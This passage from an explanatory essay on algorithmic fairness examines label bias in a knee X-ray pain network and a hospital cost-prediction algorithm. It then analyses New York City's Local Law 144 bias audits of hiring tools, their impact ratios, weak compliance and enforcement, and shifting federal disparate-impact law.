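Work from 2026 supports the claim that X-rays hold more information than the grade, but not yet the claim that this information explains Black patients' pain. *Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs* used a neural network to predict, from an X-ray of a patient's other knee, whether that knee would need replacing within five years. Among knees with the same grade, a predicted risk one standard deviation higher was associated with three times the rate of surgery, and the grade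 added almost nothing to the network's prediction. Surgery is a more objective outcome than a questionnaire, although surgeons look at X-rays when they decide whether to operate. The grade in this comparison came from software, so the network may not have beaten a radiologist. The network also lost little accuracy when the researchers blacked out the joint, which weakens the case that it works by detecting damage there.

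In *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) sorted 20,030 patients at another American health system into three groups by age, grade, pain and other illnesses. In one group, pain averaged 8 out of 10 although the knees had only moderate grades. Black patients made up 54% of this group and 39% of all the patients. After adjusting for grade, pain, age, sex and race, the group's rate of knee replacement was 27% lower than that of the older group with the worst grades.

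This confirms the pattern that Pierson and colleagues set out to explain, but Alkhatatbeh and colleagues propose a different explanation. They compare the group to patients whose nervous systems amplify pain, and suggest referring such patients for treatment of that problem instead of repeatedly treating the joint. We can't tell from their data which explanation is right, because they measured damage only with the same kind of grade whose completeness is in dispute, and didn't measure stress or sensitivity to pain.

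### An accurate forecast of the wrong quantity

The second study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined a commercial algorithm that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, such as a dedicated team of nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. The study compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

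The algorithm had no information about race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the next year, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The scores therefore nearly satisfied sufficiency with cost as the criterion.

Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic referral, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed that Black patients also had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

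Both findings can be true because Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Suppose two patients each have five illnesses, but one sees fewer specialists because they distrust doctors or can't easily get time off work. That patient's bill will be lower, so an algorithm that predicts bills perfectly will give them a lower score. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poverty, distrust and the way doctors treat Black patients as reasons for the gap, and they cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when the doctor was Black. Lack of insurance was not the reason, because everyone in the study was insured.

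Counting illnesses can understate need, because a patient must see a doctor to get a diagnosis. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis of people with poor access to care among the common faults of medical data. Here underdiagnosis probably strengthens the finding, because if Black patients had more undiagnosed illnesses than White patients, the true difference in health at a given score was larger than 26.3%.

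### Changing the target

To find out how much the choice of target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same patients. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic illnesses would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

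| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs they account for | Share of all active chronic illnesses they account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%. Many accounts give a much larger change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, attributes a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% to the new target. Those figures come from a separate simulation, in which the researchers kept the original scores but replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill.

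The simulation measures the size of the disparity, but no hospital could use it to select patients, because it relied on illnesses that doctors recorded after the scores came out and it selected by race. It also never added sick White patients from below the threshold, so the selected group was not simply the sickest 3%. The 26.7% is the better estimate of what a new target would achieve.

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same problem. It counted 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the excess fell 84% to 7,758. The patient data and training method stayed the same, and race remained excluded.

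Researchers call this fault *label bias*, because the label is the quantity an algorithm learns to predict. The remedy has since become part of routine guidance. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, for example, has developers ask whether the target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' needs. This is a good question, but a developer who believes that sick people cost more will conclude that cost is an appropriate stand-in.

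### Checks that would have passed the cost algorithm

Measuring accuracy can't answer that question, because accuracy is only how close the predictions are to the target. If the target is wrong, a more accurate algorithm reproduces the mistake more faithfully. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, published in 2026, argues that the cost algorithm would also have passed a conventional validity check. That is true if the check covers only how well the scores predict spending. A fuller check would test whether spending tracks illness equally well in each group, which is how Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault.

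Black patients qualified less often than their illness warranted, but an auditor who compared only selection rates might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them. They were 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically put forward, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as White patients to qualify. They qualified more often because they were sicker.

Doctors' decisions would not have revealed much either. Black patients made up 19.2% of those whom doctors and administrators enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, which is not significantly different. The doctors had seen the scores, so their agreement with the algorithm was partly due to its influence, as with the recruiters who approved more candidates when they knew a model had chosen them.

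*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test of whether an algorithm predicts the wrong thing. The user names at least one acceptable outcome and one that the algorithm should not be predicting, such as race. The algorithm passes only if it predicts every acceptable outcome significantly better than the forbidden one. In Coston's example from university admissions, an algorithm passed the test for gender but not for race. A failed test is inconclusive, because the dataset may be too small.

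The cost algorithm might well pass the test if race were the forbidden outcome. Black patients' scores were at the 52nd percentile on average and White patients' at the 50th, so race is hard to predict from the scores. The algorithm's fault was that this gap was too small. The test could detect that fault if the user named high cost as the forbidden outcome and illness as the acceptable one, but a user who thought of that would already suspect the target.

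### If the grade or the bills had been the truth

In both studies, the researchers could check the usual standard against a measure that did not come from it. The knee study used patients' own reports of pain, and the cost study used diagnoses and laboratory results. Testers can use the verbal section or coursework in the same way when machine and human essay scores differ.

If the knee researchers had treated the radiologists' grade as the truth, the network would have seemed to perform poorly. Its scores, converted to the same five levels, matched the grade on only 49% of knees, so an auditor would have reported a 51% error rate. The obvious correction would have been to train the network to predict the grade, which the researchers found it could learn to do very well. The corrected network would have left about nine-tenths of the racial pain gap unexplained, as the radiologists' grade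 does, and doctors would have had one more reason to look for the cause outside the knee.

If a developer had used medical spending to measure the need for care, the cost algorithm would have looked excellent and its replacement worse, because the patients the replacement ranked highest accounted for less of the spending. The developer would then have rejected the algorithm that found more of the sick patients.

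The conclusion about the cost algorithm is firmer than the one about the knee pain network, because the illness counts and laboratory results used to check the algorithm were not used to train it to predict cost. The pain reports were independent of the radiologists, but the network was trained on the same kind of report that researchers then used to test it. A network trained to predict pain should predict it better than a grade designed to describe visible damage, and the grade may still describe that damage correctly. To find out whether the network's score is a better guide to treatment, researchers would have to offer surgery at random to patients with severe pain, bad network scores and moderate radiologists' grades, and see whether it relieves their pain.

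## New York's bias audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has required a yearly bias audit of hiring tools under *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021). According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), it was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the cost algorithm by comparing its scores with patients' illnesses, but the law doesn't require auditors to compare a hiring tool's scores with any information about how well people work.

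### Which tools and which auditors

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. The city's rules narrow this to tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weights more heavily than any other criterion, or uses to overrule other conclusions. For example, a model needs an audit if an employer's shortlist depends 40% on its score, 30% on experience and 30% on a recruiter's opinion, but not if the employer weights all three equally.

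The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The rules do not bar the employer or the vendor from choosing the auditor. The auditor normally works from records of the tool's real use, which may come from several employers. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, and the published summary must explain how the test data were produced.

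### From counts to impact ratios

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and its *impact ratio*, which is the city's name for the selection-rate ratio (the group's rate divided by the highest group's). The city's rules give the example of a tool that screens CVs:

| Race or ethnicity | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
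| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49% | 0.95 |
| Two or more races | 213 | 96 | 45% | 0.87 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 119 | 52 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6%. Dividing that by the 51.7% rate for white applicants gives 0.84. The auditor repeats this calculation for men and women, and for each combination of sex and race or ethnicity.

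In the city's example, the lowest ratio among the combinations is 0.79, for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 who applied. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. A tool that gave every applicant a 50% chance would still select fewer than 40% of a group of 17 about one time in six. Because Native American women make up less than 2% of the data, the rules let an auditor leave out their ratio, but the summary must still give their number and selection rate.

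When a tool gives scores and leaves the cut-off to the employer, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. Scoring rates can differ a good deal from the rates at which the employer selects people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, women's selection rate is a quarter of men's.

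Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, rate and ratio for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. At least ten business days beforehand, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer needn't provide one. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

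### No pass mark

An employer can meet all these requirements with any set of ratios, because the law sets no threshold for rates or ratios, as *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out. In the city's second example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Only 25% of Asian women scored above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. An employer that published this result could keep using the tool under Local Law 144, though it might face a claim under another law.

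The required calculations also don't measure whether the tool predicts job performance. In the second example, the audit shows that the tool favours some groups, but nobody has to define "culture fit" or show that people with high scores do better work.

### The older federal approach

The impact ratio comes from 1978 federal guidelines. Under these guidelines, enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal employment law, has called this a rule of thumb, and a rate below four-fifths does not prove discrimination.

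A low ratio is only the first step in a federal case. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the traditional order of proof. First, the plaintiffs show that a particular practice causes a significant disparity. The employer can then answer that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. The plaintiffs can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

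Suppose a warehouse gives applicants a lifting test that 80% of men and 40% of women pass, a ratio of 0.50. The company could validate the test by showing that people who do well on it go on to move more parcels per hour. Without that evidence, it would be turning women away for no good reason. But if the warehouse provides trolleys, a trial shift with a trolley might predict performance just as well, and women might pass it at 90% of the men's rate. The company would then have little justification for keeping the lifting test.

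Under the federal sequence, a gap between groups prompts a check against evidence about the work. This check is incomplete, because a test can predict performance well overall and still score one group too low. To rule that out, an auditor would also need to check the fairness criteria of separation and sufficiency. But the federal sequence does require someone to produce a criterion for job performance, which New York's calculations do not.

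The outcome of a case can depend on how effective an alternative has to be. Li and colleagues tested two hiring models. The one that gave extra credit to unfamiliar kinds of applicant would have picked far more Black and Hispanic applicants, but its estimated hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the other's. That difference rules the model out if an alternative must be equally effective, but the model is a strong candidate if it only has to be effective enough, since it still did much better than the recruiters.

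### Where federal enforcement stands

The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 would make all three steps harder for plaintiffs. According to Knappenberger, they would have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity and that their alternative would serve the employer's purpose equally well. The department also presumes that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are job-related, so an employer could be liable only for an irrational or arbitrary practice. An employer that can rely on that presumption has much less reason to check whether a tool's scores predict anything.

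A ratio used as a quota could pressure employers to decide by race, which is the opinion's objection. But under the traditional sequence, an employer could keep a test with a low ratio by showing that it was job-related and that no less discriminatory alternative would do. Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026) reports that law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works.

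Meanwhile, the EEOC is moving away from this kind of evidence. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices that unintentionally discriminate. *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 8 December 2026) reports that the commission voted 2–1 to stop collecting data on the race and sex of companies' workers. Local Law 144 defines its categories as those that employers must report to the EEOC, so if federal law no longer requires the reports, New York City may need to write its own list of categories.

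In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company that sells hiring software, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (WSB-TV, 2026). In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, which lets the case proceed but doesn't mean that anyone has proved bias (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). New York's audits don't cover age or disability, so they would be little help with two of Mobley's three grounds.

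The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires more of the evidence that could prove bias than New York's law does. It classes hiring systems as high-risk and requires developers to examine their data for possible biases, state how accurate the system is and make it keep logs. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. A stated accuracy would be more informative than an impact ratio, but it would still depend on the outcome the developer chose to predict, as it did for the cost algorithm, which predicted costs accurately.

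### How many employers comply

Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that their tools don't influence hiring decisions enough to need an audit. Outsiders can't tell which explanation applies, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

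The same freedom makes it hard to generalize from the published results. An employer with bad ratios could give the tool's score less weight, so that the tool no longer needs an audit, and publish nothing. The published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, posted by 31 organisations. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a counterpart from 2024, although an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year.

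The state comptroller then reviewed how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and called its system ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. The comptroller's staff also checked 32 companies whose published audits the department had already reviewed, and found at least 17 potential problems where the department had found one.

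These 32 companies had all published something, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that published no audit. The potential violations concerned matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the results appeared. A company could fix all of them without making its tool more accurate.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, reports that the city fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. The city declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up ways to find violations that nobody had complained about. DCI carries out these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. Enforcement may now be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes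 a larger budget and a new commissioner with an interest in algorithmic decisions, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

### What the published ratios are worth

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Some of these low ratios may be due to chance, because an audit can contain more than twenty ratios, some for very small groups, and the highest rate in each comparison may be high partly by luck. When the researchers counted each breakdown separately (by sex, by race, and by the two combined), 23% included a ratio below 0.8, but none of the breakdowns by sex alone did.

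Missing data could also hide low ratios. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several there were far more unknown applicants than known ones. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* people are unknown, then

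s / (n + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

In the city's CV-screening example, the demographic group of 250 applicants was unknown. If they were all Black and the tool rejected them all, the impact ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.27. On this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the ratios across the published audits could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, 28% of the ratios could still have been below 0.8. The ratio for Black applicants in the city's example could then be as low as 0.77.

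Pooling data across employers can hide one employer's results. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.50. It combines its records with those of other employers that selected 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women. The pooled rates are 50% for men and 47.7% for women, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.95. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Several companies using tools from the vendor HireVue seem to have posted results from the same analyses.

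Test data can be worse. At least one audit used randomly generated applicant scores, which have nothing to do with how the tool treats real people.

### Groups and errors outside the audit

Applicants who write without AI, or with a cheap model, are not a protected category, so auditors don't have to calculate an impact ratio for them. The screening models described earlier gave lower scores to letters by the two smallest writing models, and a New York audit could miss this. Suppose a screener selects 60% of applicants with AI-written letters and 20% of the others. If men and women use AI equally often, the impact ratio by sex is 1.00. If 70% of men and 50% of women use it, the selection rates are 48% and 40%, and the ratio is 0.83, which is still above the four-fifths mark.

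An auditor could calculate an impact ratio by writing tool if applicants said which one they used. Like the other impact ratios, it would show who gained from the tool but not whether they deserved to.

Selection rates alone don't show how well a tool measures applicants' abilities. Drawing lots would produce equal rates across groups without measuring anything. If a clinic needs receptionists who speak Spanish, a good test of spoken Spanish will select Hispanic applicants at a higher rate than others. The ratios for the other groups might be 0.3 or lower even if the test assessed every applicant correctly.

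### The case for a simple ratio

Supporters of simple ratios can reply that better evidence is seldom available. Validating a hiring tool can take years and requires the employer to record how people work. An employer that pays for a validation study can also choose a flattering criterion, such as ratings by managers who prefer the same kinds of people the tool selects. A ratio needs only counts, costs little, and lets outsiders compare tools. If a tool selects one group half as often as another, the ratio shows this however the employer defines merit.

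This is a good argument for publishing the ratios. Without them, nobody would know which tools to examine first, and Gerchick and colleagues couldn't have compared the 116 audits. But the published ratios are less comparable than they look. Under the city's definition, auditors divide each group's rate by the highest rate, so no ratio can be higher than 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Differences in pooling, missing data and cut-offs also make the ratios harder to compare.

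The ratios have also been fairly easy to explain away. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the published version didn't say how many applicants were in each group. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed", even in audits where the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no case where it said a tool had failed.

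A regulator could keep the ratio, which is cheap to calculate, and use it to decide which tools to spend money validating, much as the federal sequence did. This wouldn't catch a tool that treats the listed groups equally but measures applicants badly, so the regulator would also need to examine some tools with good ratios, perhaps chosen at random.

### Records for a fuller audit

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that the rules leave auditors to decide how to gain access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work in auditing, wrote software to automate the required audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they list areas that need attention, including the data requirements, the groups covered and the impact ratio.

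To find out whether a gap is an error, an auditor would need:

- each application as the tool received it, with the score and the version of the tool, so that the auditor can change one feature, such as the name or the writing style, and score the application again;
- the cut-off for each job and the recruiter's final decision, kept separately for each employer;
- applicants' sex and race, and the number who didn't give them;
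- interview results and later work, including those of some applicants whom the employer advanced at random despite low scores;
- the employer's evidence that the score is related to the job, and the results of any alternatives it tried;
- which applicants used a writing model, and which model they used.

No single party is likely to have all of this. The vendor may have the scores and the old versions of the model, the employer has the work records, and often only the applicant knows which chatbot wrote the letter. New York's law and rules don't give an auditor the right to demand any of it.
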